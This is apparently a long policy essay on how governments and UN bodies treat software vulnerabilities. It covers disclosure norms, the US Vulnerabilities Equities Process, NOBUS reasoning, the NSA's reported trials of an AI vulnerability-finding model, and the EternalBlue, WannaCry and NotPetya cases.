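| 2021 | The United States and Israel adopt civilian disclosure policies |
| 2023 | Germany adopts a civilian policy, and an EU directive requiring every member state to name a national coordinator enters into force |

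Activity increased after 2015, but the movement was already under way, and companies were opening similar programmes in the same years. Governments rarely connect their policies to the norm. Herpig thinks it very likely that some are following the norm without knowing it. If officials have never heard of it, it can hardly have changed their minds. It may still have helped a little, for instance by giving a foreign ministry a reason to press other departments for a disclosure policy.

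Almost every entry in the table concerns flaws that outsiders find and report. The exception is the US vulnerabilities equities process, which began five years before the norm.

Governments have been inconsistent even in encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Researchers want legal protection more than almost anything else, because in many countries testing someone's system can be a crime. Herpig found that many companies and campaign groups had raised this in connection with the norm, but hardly any governments had. In 2024 the UN members negotiating a convention against cybercrime, all of which had promised to encourage responsible reporting, agreed a draft that lets each state decide whether a hacker's intent matters. A researcher who might be rewarded for reporting Gatehouse in one country may be prosecuted for the same work in another.

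### The guidance of 2021

A later group, with experts from 25 countries, set out to explain the eleven norms. Its report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), fills some of the gaps in five paragraphs on norm 13(j). The experts named coordinated disclosure as a process that can reduce the harm from vulnerable products, which supports Herpig's reading of "responsible". They also suggested legal protection for researchers. They wanted vulnerabilities "addressed quickly", but set no deadline. Their aim was to give malicious actors less chance to exploit the vulnerabilities, though governments do not usually count their own intelligence agencies as malicious actors.

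Paragraph 62 is the important passage on vulnerabilities that governments find themselves. In it, the experts suggested that states might adopt "impartial legal frameworks", along with policies, for deciding what to do with vulnerabilities. An equities process would fit this description, but so would an office procedure for sorting reports from the public, and a government that had only the procedure could claim to have followed the advice. Nobody has defined "impartial" either, and each government judges its own process. Few outsiders would call a process impartial if the agencies that want to keep flaws secret hold most of the votes.

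The same paragraph suggests that states could curb the commercial distribution of vulnerabilities, an idea that was missing in 2015. This is aimed at brokers who buy flaws from researchers and sell them to governments and others. Such a rule might stop a broker from selling Gatehouse, but it would not affect an agency whose own staff had found it.

The strongest wording in the 2021 report is in the guidance on norm 13(i). In paragraph 58(c), the experts suggested that states consider measures to prohibit both hidden functions and "the exploitation of vulnerabilities in ICT products" that may compromise systems and networks. Read literally, this would stop the agency from using Gatehouse at all, whether or not it reported the flaw. The group is very unlikely to have meant that. The measures are ones a state would adopt at the national level, such as ordinary criminal law against hacking, and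 the experts repeated the 2015 reservation about lawful action. The American, Russian and Chinese experts are also unlikely to have agreed to outlaw their own agencies' work in a sub-paragraph about supply chains. Still, a government that wanted a firmer commitment could quote the wording.

### The working group and the report of 2025

From 2021 to 2025, the discussion moved to a working group open to all UN members. According to a review by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's institute for disarmament research, delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times over eleven sessions, and much of the time they argued about whether to carry out the existing norms or write new ones. Most participating states wanted to concentrate on the existing ones. Russia, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and a few others thought voluntary norms were too weak. Russia also submitted a draft treaty on information security, co-sponsored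 by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. Several states strongly opposed a new treaty because they saw the real problem as poor compliance with what states had already accepted.

Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most developed capabilities. Whatever its motives, the argument is somewhat persuasive for vulnerabilities. Countries with few skilled people find few flaws themselves and depend on others to report the rest, while a country with many can encourage everyone else to report, benefit from safer software, and keep secret the flaws its own agencies find.

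The group agreed no new norms, but it produced a checklist, annexed to a 2024 United Nations progress report, with six voluntary actions for norm 13(j). Four are for governments to take at home: adopt a disclosure policy, write guidance with industry, make it easier for countries to cooperate on reports, and protect researchers in law. The framework for deciding how to handle vulnerabilities is listed separately, under actions that require international cooperation. This is odd, because the experts of 2021 had suggested such frameworks for the national level too, and a government can set up an equities process without foreign help. A government can therefore complete every national action for norm 13(j) and still have no procedure for handling the flaws it finds itself.

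The group finished in July 2025. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states expressed concern about the exploitation of vulnerabilities in ICT products and about a growing market for such vulnerabilities, including on the dark web. They reaffirmed all eleven norms in general terms and restated five with comments, including norm 13(i) but not norm 13(j).

An earlier version may have included such a passage. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker apparently from outside the government delegations comments on a revised draft, probably of this report, and welcomes its text on "norms E and J", which cover human rights and reporting vulnerabilities. The adopted section on norms comments on neither. The group worked by consensus, so a single state's objection could have been enough to remove the passage, though it could equally have been cut to shorten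 the text. The omission does not weaken the norm's status. But after four years of discussion, UN members had added nothing to the 2021 guidance on reporting vulnerabilities except the checklist, which largely repeats it.

The 2025 report discusses AI only briefly. States noted that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, citing AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also noted that new technologies could create both vulnerabilities and security solutions. The report does not mention AI finding flaws faster than makers can repair them, which is unsurprising because it came nine months before Project Glasswing.

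In 2026 a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over from the working group. Its mandate covers the existing norms, how to carry them out, and possible new norms, and states have agreed to keep updating the checklist there. A government that wanted wording on AI-found flaws could therefore propose it there. Adding it to the checklist would be easier, because that would not reopen the dispute over new norms. But the Global Mechanism also works by consensus, so any state that relies on a stockpile can block text that threatens it. UNIDIR suggests that the forum discuss voluntary norms and binding rules separately, because delegations in the working group kept blurring the two.

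### Microsoft's proposal for a treaty

Most attempts to go further than norm 13(j) have come from outside the UN. Microsoft made the most demanding one in February 2017, when its president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. The proposed treaty would protect civilians from attacks by governments in peacetime, much as the Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them in war. It would also require governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them".

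Smith's proposal covers most of what norm 13(j) leaves out. It would require governments themselves to report flaws to the software's maker, and it explicitly forbids stockpiling. An agency that found Gatehouse would have to tell the company and could not use the flaw even while waiting for the patch. The proposal set no deadline, however. Smith also wanted an independent body to investigate attacks and name the governments behind them. Such a body might have traced an intrusion through Gatehouse back to the agency, but it could not have found a flaw the agency was keeping and had not yet used.

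In December 2014, while the UN experts were still meeting, Microsoft had made a softer proposal that governments adopt a policy on vulnerabilities with "a strong mandate" to report them to vendors. The idea of a duty on governments was therefore already in circulation when the experts chose the word "encourage".

No government took up the convention as a draft treaty. Governments with hacking agencies would have lost a valuable source of intelligence, with no way to check whether their rivals had given it up too. Microsoft also stood to benefit, because its products are among those that governments most want to break into, and it would have received the vulnerability reports for free. Whatever the proposal's merits, this made it easy to dismiss as a company asking states to test its products.

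Support came from other companies instead. In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 others signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect their customers and not to help governments attack innocent people. The accord covered only the companies' own conduct and left out the demand that governments report vulnerabilities. There is no public sign that any state stopped keeping vulnerabilities because of Smith's proposal. The US government published new rules for its equities process in November 2017, but they still allowed agencies to keep vulnerabilities. The timing probably had more to do with the theft of American hacking tools, which had come to light since 2016.

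### A presumption in favour of disclosure

In November 2018, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace made a proposal that governments might accept. It asked states to create "procedurally transparent frameworks to assess whether and when to disclose" the unpublished flaws they know about, and said the "default presumption should be in favor of disclosure." The commission's members were former officials, engineers and academics who served as individuals, and its funders included the Dutch government and Microsoft.

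The commission's norm covers every flaw that a government knows about, including those an agency finds or buys. Unlike Microsoft, the commission accepted that a government may sometimes keep a flaw, but its presumption in favor of disclosure means that the officials who want to keep one have to make the case. To keep Gatehouse, they would have to persuade their colleagues that the intelligence is worth the danger to the hospitals, and if they failed, the government would report the flaw to its maker. Without the presumption, the officials who want to report it might have to show that someone else was likely to find it, which they can rarely do.

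The practical effect of this depends on how easily agencies can override the presumption of disclosure. A process can be "procedurally transparent" because its rules are public, even if nobody outside the government can see how many flaws it reported, how many it kept or for how long. An agency could start every case with a presumption of disclosure and still withhold every flaw it cared about.

Of the three proposals, this one is closest to what some governments went on to do. Herpig lists the Netherlands, the UK and Australia as having made an equities process public, and also cites a published Canadian framework. Other governments may have secret ones. Germany had been trying to set one up since at least 2018 but had not succeeded by late 2024. The commission deserves little credit for these processes, though. The American process was already eight years old when the commission made its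 proposal, and the British government published its own only weeks afterward, so officials must have been working on it beforehand. All the governments on Herpig's list are close allies of the United States and could have learned from it directly.

In the UN debates, Canada, India and the UK have mentioned equities processes, which governments use to decide which flaws to keep, in connection with norm 13(j). Egypt and Pakistan's objection to stockpiling is partly fair, because a government that sets up such a process has announced that it will keep some flaws. Without one, however, agencies usually keep flaws anyway.

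### The Pall Mall code and the market for flaws

France and the UK started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. It covers commercial intrusion tools, such as spyware sold to police forces, and the trade in vulnerabilities that supplies their makers. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. According to its title, the code aims to "Tackle the Proliferation and Irresponsible Use" of these capabilities, and its four headings are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Just over twenty states endorsed it at the start, most of them European. China and Russia did not, and neither did Israel, where several of the best-known spyware companies began.

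The code is based on the view that governments may buy and use such tools if they do so lawfully and under supervision. If the agency bought Gatehouse from a broker, a government that followed the code would examine the seller closely, limit who could use the exploit and against whom, and arrange an independent review of the operation. It would not have to tell the maker about the vulnerability. The code is therefore closer to norm 13(i), which addresses the spread of malicious tools, than to the norm on reporting.

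The Pall Mall Process has so far had its clearest effect on other texts. UNIDIR found that it and other outside efforts sharpened the discussion of commercial tools in the UN working group. The UK, France, Australia and Ghana wanted strong language, while Brazil, Iran and Russia resisted anything that might create new regulatory obligations or make it harder for developing countries to buy tools lawfully. The final UN report of 2025 warns about the market but also says that measures against it should not keep developing countries from using such tools consistently with international law. As with paragraph 10 of the 2015 report, an appeal to international law does little to restrain a government that keeps a flaw without using it.

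Rules for the market would matter most if governments had to buy the flaws they use, and many do because they lack the people to find their own. An agency with a model as capable as Mythos Preview might no longer need to. If it found Gatehouse with such a model, it would have no seller to vet or purchase to account for. The code's rules on use and oversight could still apply to what it did with the exploit, but curbing the trade in vulnerabilities would not reduce its supply of them.

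## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process and why intelligence agencies want to keep some flaws

No international rule stops an agency from keeping the Gatehouse flaw, so its own government must decide whether it may. The United States has the best-documented procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It covers flaws from anywhere in the federal government, though most of the argument is about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American networks. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) trace the process to flaws so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers.

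The government wrote the first rules in 2010 and kept them secret. It revealed the process in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library behind many websites. The office of the director of national intelligence denied this and said the government would have reported such a serious flaw because its process favoured disclosure. But the agencies had hardly used the process in its first three years. In *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that only the NSA had been reviewing flaws, and only internally. A lawsuit led to the charter's release in 2016, and the White House published a revised one in November 2017.

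### Gatehouse under the 2017 charter

Suppose an NSA team finds the Gatehouse flaw and wants to keep it, but the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect hospitals, objects.

| Step | Time allowed | What happens to Gatehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | As soon as practicable | The NSA describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends keeping it |
| Notice | 1 business day | The secretariat tells the other agencies |
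| Response | 5 business days | Homeland Security objects |
| Discussion | 7 business days | The two sides look for a compromise and fail |
| Decision | The board's next monthly meeting, or sooner | The board votes if its members cannot agree |
| Dispute | 5 business days | The losing side may take the case to the National Security Council |
| Report to the maker | 7 business days, where possible | The NSA tells the company, if the board chose disclosure |
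| Review | Every year | The board looks at the flaw again, if it chose to keep it |

If Homeland Security wins, the maker of Gatehouse learns of the flaw five to ten weeks after the NSA submits it, or later if anyone appeals. The patch then takes another 47 days. The public text does not appear to bar the NSA from using the flaw during the review.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. Four (Defense, Justice, the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence) run or oversee operations that use such flaws. The other six are Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. The first four do not have a majority, but State and Treasury read intelligence gathered using the flaws, and the NSA, which has the most to lose from disclosure, runs the secretariat. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the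 process, told Zetter that the public does not know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

The board also has options between reporting a flaw and keeping it secret. It can restrict how agencies use the flaw, warn a few organisations or allies, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. For Gatehouse, the board might let the NSA read one foreign ministry's mail for three months and then require it to report the flaw. That would be a sensible compromise for many flaws, but outsiders cannot know how often the board chooses it.

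The process is presidential policy. Congress has written only the reporting duties into law, so a president can change the rest, as long as the administration tells the intelligence committees. Healey told Zetter that the default could easily flip, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless someone gave a reason to disclose it.

### What the board weighs

The charter makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An annex groups the factors members should consider into four categories: defence, operations, relations with industry and relations with other countries.

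On defence, members consider how widely the product is used, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. Gatehouse is a high risk on all three counts, because hospitals depend on it and anyone on the internet can reach it. Members also consider whether enough customers would install a patch to offset the help that releasing it would give attackers. This supports the NSA's case for keeping the flaw, because many Gatehouse customers would take months to update and some never would.

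On operations, the NSA would have to show what the flaw has produced or could produce, whether it works against high-priority targets, and whether the agency has another way into them. The considerations about industry and foreign relations both concern what would happen if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The maker of Gatehouse might stop cooperating with American agencies, and allied governments with exposed hospitals would be angry.

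The annex assigns no weights to its considerations, so two members can agree on every fact about Gatehouse and still vote differently. Many of the facts are also hard to get. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from flaws in its own software, because it can't easily see how many other firms have built the faulty code into medical devices or banking machines. A government board knows less about Gatehouse than its maker does, and it can't consult the maker without revealing the flaw.

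### Flaws that never reach the board

The process applies only to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It excludes badly configured systems and products designed without security, which is reasonable because the maker may have nothing to patch. Other exemptions matter more. Gatehouse would skip the review if the NSA had bought it from a broker under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign agency on condition of secrecy. The charter also exempts some sensitive operations, whose details are in a classified annex. An agency must still report an exempt flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many such flaws each agency has.

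In one well-known case, a contract kept a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid a company to unlock the work iPhone of a county employee who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau said it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details, so it had nothing to submit for review. The Washington Post later reported that the method relied on a flaw in code from Mozilla, which happened to fix it a month or two after the FBI unlocked the phone.

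Many of the flaws that agencies hold may be covered by secrecy agreements, because a broker who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on one. These agreements can exempt a flaw from the review, so an agency that wants to avoid the review has a reason to accept them.

### Ninety-one per cent of an unknown number

In 2015 the NSA announced that it had released more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. The government has since repeated that it discloses over 90%. The NSA's remaining 9% included flaws that makers had fixed before it told them, so the share it deliberately kept was smaller.

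These percentages are much less informative than they look. An agency that reported 91 crashes in little-used image converters and kept nine flaws like Gatehouse would have a disclosure rate of 91%. The rate also excludes exempt flaws and doesn't reflect when the others were disclosed. Reuters reported in 2015, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them.

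The first official count came out in early 2025, when Wyden published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, 29 of them new submissions and 10 reconsidered from earlier years. Zetter takes the ten to be flaws that the board had previously voted to keep. Knowing why the board changed its mind would be useful, because if someone else had started using those flaws, that would be direct evidence about rediscovery.

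The count includes the flaws disclosed but not the total reviewed. If the government still disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, 39 disclosures would mean it reviewed about 43 and kept four. If it disclosed half, it kept 39. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study in which one seller's flaws generally lasted seven years or more. If kept flaws lasted seven years, keeping four a year would build a stockpile of about 28, and keeping 39 a year would build one of about 270. Healey estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens, which is closer to the lower figure, but the official count is consistent with both.

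U.S. law requires the director of national intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws the agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded, but that report is secret. The law makes public only the number disclosed and the number of those known to have been patched. When Zetter wrote, the director's office had released figures for only one year, and it left out the number patched because the intelligence community does not collect it. It is surprising that the government does not track this, since disclosing a flaw protects nobody until the maker fixes it.

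### The British version

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of its process in November 2018. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies look at a flaw first, and if they can't agree, it goes to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The hardest cases can go to the director of GCHQ and the foreign secretary. The default is again to disclose, and at least once a year the board reviews any decision to keep a flaw.

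In the United States, a committee of departments votes on whether to disclose a flaw, with the NSA as secretary. In Britain, the decision mostly stays inside the intelligence agency GCHQ, though its cyber-defence staff chair the process. Britain also has an outside check that the American process lacks, because the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge with access to secret material, oversees GCHQ's process.

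GCHQ's exemptions are similar. It doesn't put a flaw through the process if an ally has already considered it or if the maker no longer supports the software. Leaving out unsupported software makes some sense because nobody will write a patch, but many hospitals run it for years and could at least disconnect it if warned. GCHQ's outline gives no figures, so its results are even harder for outsiders to judge than the American ones.

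### The intelligence that a report would cost

The agencies' basic argument is that they can get some intelligence only by exploiting undisclosed flaws. Rob Joyce, who had led the NSA's hacking unit, ran cybersecurity policy at the White House when the charter came out. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes a blog post in which he described the targets as "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Suppose the NSA uses Gatehouse to read the mail of a foreign ministry whose government is preparing an invasion. Once the maker publishes a patch, the ministry installs it, and the agency may need a year to find another way in. Any warnings missed during that year would not appear in a count of vulnerabilities. The hospitals may never have been in danger, because perhaps no one else knew about the flaw.

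This is a serious argument, and critics who treat every kept flaw as negligence do not really answer it. But agencies have other ways into most networks. Joyce said in a 2016 talk that government hackers use zero-days less often than people think, because other routes are easier and less risky. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who has already installed another means of access. Agencies therefore lose the most by reporting a flaw when they need it against the small set of careful targets that patch quickly and watch their networks closely. An agency that wants to keep Gatehouse should have to name such a target.

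### Whether nobody else can find it

The agencies' case depends most on NOBUS ("nobody but us"), the judgement that no rival can exploit a particular flaw. If that judgement is right, secrecy does the public almost no harm. The argument was originally about resources. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that would take four acres of supercomputers to exploit. A rival without the computers could know about the weakness and still be unable to use it.

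By contrast, anyone who reads the code closely can find Gatehouse, because the code never checks the length of the user name. Judging whether others would find a flaw of this kind always meant guessing how many skilled people were looking, and AI has made that guess less reliable. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes them to believe that nobody can now limit powerful hacking ability to benign actors. Most of these agencies belong to the same organisations that collect signals intelligence. They cannot easily warn the public that everyone will soon have such tools and also tell a review board that nobody else will find Gatehouse.

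Even flaws in encryption now look less safe to treat as NOBUS ("nobody but us"). On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat but did not name the affected systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew. If it did, it was relying on an advantage that it lost when private companies made the same discoveries.

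*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that the NSA then asked AI laboratories to pause their cryptographic research and limit further work to small teams that cooperate with the agency. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that such limits could stifle independent research. A pause makes sense for defense, because replacing encryption takes years and the NSA was publicly urging the owners of classified systems to hurry. But it would also help the NSA stay ahead of everyone else, and outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger.

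### Reports that give operations away

Reporting a flaw can also expose past operations. When the maker of Gatehouse publishes its patch, the foreign ministry can search its old logs for overlong user names and find that someone has been reading its mail since spring. Other victims can do the same, and if they compare what they find, they may connect intrusions that had looked unrelated. If they learn that the report came from the NSA, they also know whom to blame. Rivals may even learn from a clever flaw how the agency's researchers think, which helps them look for similar flaws.

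An agency can reduce this risk by waiting until an operation ends or by having someone else send the report. It can also report openly when it has less to hide. In January 2020 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. AI may also help by increasing the number of reports. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had sent about 5,000 to open-source projects, and among so many, a report on Gatehouse from an obscure security firm would attract little attention. Old logs remain a problem, especially for flaws that an agency has used heavily. The longer the agency uses Gatehouse, the more traces it leaves, which is a reason to use a flaw sparingly and report it early.

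### Rivals who keep theirs and brokers who stop selling

If the United States reported every flaw it found, China and Russia could still keep theirs secret. Widely used software would become safer for everyone, including Chinese ministries, and American agencies would lose access to those ministries' systems. Defenders of the stockpile compare this to disarming alone. Daniel made a milder version of the argument in 2014, writing that a huge stockpile would not be in the national interest but that this did not mean giving up the tool completely.

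The comparison with weapons is only partly right. Scrapping a missile leaves a rival's missiles intact, but if the NSA reports Gatehouse and the rival also knows about it, the patch makes the flaw useless to both. Reporting can therefore make sense without a promise from the other side, particularly for a country whose companies and hospitals depend heavily on software. If the rival has found different flaws, though, the agencies are right that they would lose something and the rival would not. A reciprocal commitment would help with that, provided each side could believe the other.

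Buying flaws from brokers gives agencies a commercial reason for secrecy. If a researcher sells Gatehouse to one government and that government tells the maker, the researcher loses the chance to sell it to others. If the American government reported the flaws it bought, sellers would charge it far more or go elsewhere, possibly to less scrupulous governments. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, nevertheless proposed in 2016 that the government ban secrecy agreements with sellers. As a very large customer, it could presumably pay for exclusive rights and report a flaw when it had finished using it, though some sellers would probably still refuse.

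AI may make this dispute less important for the NSA, which can search for flaws itself, than for a police force that can't. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how AI tools can now help spyware vendors at every stage from scanning code to building exploits, work that used to require talent few of them could afford. If this brings in more sellers, each would find it harder to dictate secrecy terms, but more people would also hold the same flaws.

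### Locked phones

Police, by contrast, complain that Apple and Google encrypt phones so that even the companies can't unlock them. A detective with a valid warrant may therefore be unable to read a murder suspect's messages. A software flaw can give the detective access. Police forces have often asked instead for a backdoor, a deliberate means of access in every phone. Using an existing flaw against one suspect under a court order does less damage than a backdoor would, and some prominent opponents of backdoors agree.

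In a 2014 paper, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau defended this kind of lawful hacking but also wanted police to report the flaws promptly. They thought that patches arrive and spread slowly enough for investigators to keep using the flaws in the meantime. Phones now update faster than most computers, which weakens this argument for phones that suspects still carry. It applies better to phones that police have already seized, because those normally stay on their old software.

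An iPhone that nobody has used for 72 hours restarts itself and becomes harder to break into. Schneier (2026), in *Another Historic Cipher Falls to AI*, relays a report that Magnet Forensics, which makes the GrayKey unlocking tool, is using a flaw to get around this. If Apple learned the details, it could protect the iPhones that police seize in future as well as those that thieves steal. But the flaw belongs to Magnet Forensics, and its police customers may know no more about it than the FBI knew in 2016. A commitment that bound only government agencies would probably not cover the flaw.

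### The NSA's trials of Mythos

The NSA was among the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says the agency used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft software and compared it with its other tools. It had also been scanning its own systems for weaknesses. The model's speed and efficiency reportedly impressed the agency.

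The officials who described the trials did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of any of them. It is not publicly known whether the NSA told Microsoft, or whether any part of the government has used Mythos for offensive operations. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had commented on the agency's use of the model when The CyberWire covered it. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones China is trying to copy* repeats a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt the model, and that the agency could use it against networks in China and Iran. The claim is second-hand and relies on anonymous sources, so it deserves caution, but it would be odd for an agency with the NSA's job not to consider such use.

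The most interesting unanswered question is whether the NSA already knew of the flaws. If Mythos found a Windows flaw that the NSA had been keeping, the agency would know that others could find it too, because Microsoft had the same model and people outside the programme would soon have comparable ones. Under the rules Zetter describes, an agency must alert the secretariat if it learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting a kept flaw, and the board then has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. There seems to be no such rule for a kept flaw that a commercial model has found, so it could wait up to a year for its next review.

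An agency could cheaply test whether others are likely to find the flaws it holds by running the best available models over every affected program. It could then send any flaw the models found back to the board at once. Failing to find a flaw would prove little, since next year's models might find it. But finding one would be very good evidence against NOBUS, and the agency could run the test without telling anyone outside the government.

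The exemptions for purchases and foreign partners do not cover new flaws from such trials, because the agency found them itself. But a model produces thousands of candidates, and someone has to check each one before it clearly counts as a vulnerability. An agency could check only the candidates that looked useful for spying, and nothing in the charter obviously requires it to check the rest. Congress might hear about this, because the U.S. Code gives an intelligence agency 30 days to tell the intelligence committees about any significant change in how it decides what to submit for review.

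### Green's forecast

Matthew Green, an American cryptographer, thinks AI will take exploits away from governments whatever the disclosure rules are. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarises Green's argument that encryption pushed governments towards hacking, which created a market for exploits that depends on a supply of undiscovered flaws. If software companies use AI to search their code continuously and repair the flaws they find, that supply shrinks, even if no government ever reports a flaw.

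Green forecasts that within two years the most important programs will probably have no remotely exploitable flaws left, according to lines from the post quoted by readers of the forum Hacker News. Green welcomes this but expects governments to react badly. When police could buy a way into a phone, they had less need to fight Apple over backdoors. If they could no longer do so, they would press for backdoors again, and foreign spies would try to exploit those too.

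Several of the forum's readers doubted the premise, arguing that companies are using AI to write far more code than before and that new code brings new flaws. Another reader answered that agencies get into phones mainly through the operating system's low-level code, which changes slowly and which Apple and Google have the resources to protect.

The evidence from Project Glasswing fits that answer. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, points out that the 271 flaws Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox will never again be available to attackers. Mozilla has paid staff, as Apple and Google do, whereas open-source maintainers had more than 4,000 of Anthropic's reports waiting in November. Green's forecast is therefore plausible for phones and browsers but much less plausible for products like Gatehouse. Even for browsers it may be premature. Mythos Preview found more than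 ten times as many flaws in Firefox as an earlier model had, which one would not expect if Firefox were running out of flaws. The forecast would have better support if a stronger model searched the same code and found fewer.

### Whether abundance makes a flaw cheaper to give up

An agency with thousands of flaws can spare one more easily than an agency with three, but reporting a flaw also does more good when there are few of them. A writer at Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, considers the biggest unknown to be whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of 6,000 makes no difference.

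Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in a program within a year. If the program has n flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With two flaws that is 36%, and if the NSA reports one of them it falls to 20%. With 30 flaws, one report lowers the chance only from 99.88% to 99.85%. If the NSA is equally likely to find each flaw, its chance of replacing the one it reported within a year is 20% in the program with two flaws, while in the program with 30 it is almost certain to succeed. So when flaws are abundant, reporting one barely reduces the agency's ability to break in and barely protects the hospitals. Both effects are much larger when flaws are scarce.

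The abundance of flaws therefore doesn't by itself determine whether to report one, but it is a reason to decide about them as a batch. In the program with 30 flaws, a board that considered each one separately would find almost no defensive benefit in any early report and might keep them all. Yet reporting 28 of them would cut the attacker's chance of success from nearly 100% to 36%.

Real flaws also differ in how easy they are to find. If a commercial model can find a flaw in an afternoon, attackers will find it too and the maker will soon remove it, so an agency loses little by reporting it. The most valuable flaws are the few that survive repeated searches of well-maintained software, such as a phone's operating system. If Green is right, each of these will become more valuable for as long as it lasts, and agencies will resist reporting it more strongly than they do now. But a flaw that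 once worked for seven years might work for only one, and an agency that expects to lose a flaw soon has less to gain by keeping it secret.

The equities process was not designed to review large batches of flaws. Its board normally meets monthly, and the process led to 39 disclosures in one year. If the NSA submitted 3,000 flaws found by an AI model and recommended keeping them all, Homeland Security would have five business days to identify the ones that threatened hospitals. It would miss most of those, and where nobody objected, the NSA's recommendation would probably stand. Healey and Daniel now want to move beyond the process altogether.

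## EternalBlue and the chance that someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a software flaw secret works for an agency only as long as no one else has it. The best-known case is EternalBlue, the code name of the NSA's tool for exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Secrecy worked for the NSA for more than five years and then failed badly.

### From secret tool to public download

The NSA was using EternalBlue by early 2012. In a Washington Post account that the Daily Herald also ran, as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, former employees said officials marvelled at the tool's power and the havoc it could cause if it got loose. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft. One former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. But another feared that a target would notice the tool and turn it on the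 United States, which would have put the whole Department of Defense at risk.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, starting with some that targeted Cisco and Fortinet network equipment. Investigators soon discounted both a leak by an insider and a break-in at the agency's headquarters, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). They were instead examining whether someone working for the NSA had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them.

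When NSA officials learned that EternalBlue had been stolen, they warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. Goodin writes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, so the patch looked to customers like any other critical Windows update. A month later the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and two large attacks followed.

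| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry was ransomware that used a modified EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. SC Magazine reported at the time that it had infected more than 300,000 computers. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and estimated that they had cancelled over 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Rough estimates of the worldwide cost ran to billions of dollars. The damage would have been greater if a British researcher had not found a way to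 stop the program on its first day. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It began in Ukraine with a tampered update of the M.E.Doc accounting program and spread through the networks of international companies that did business there. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

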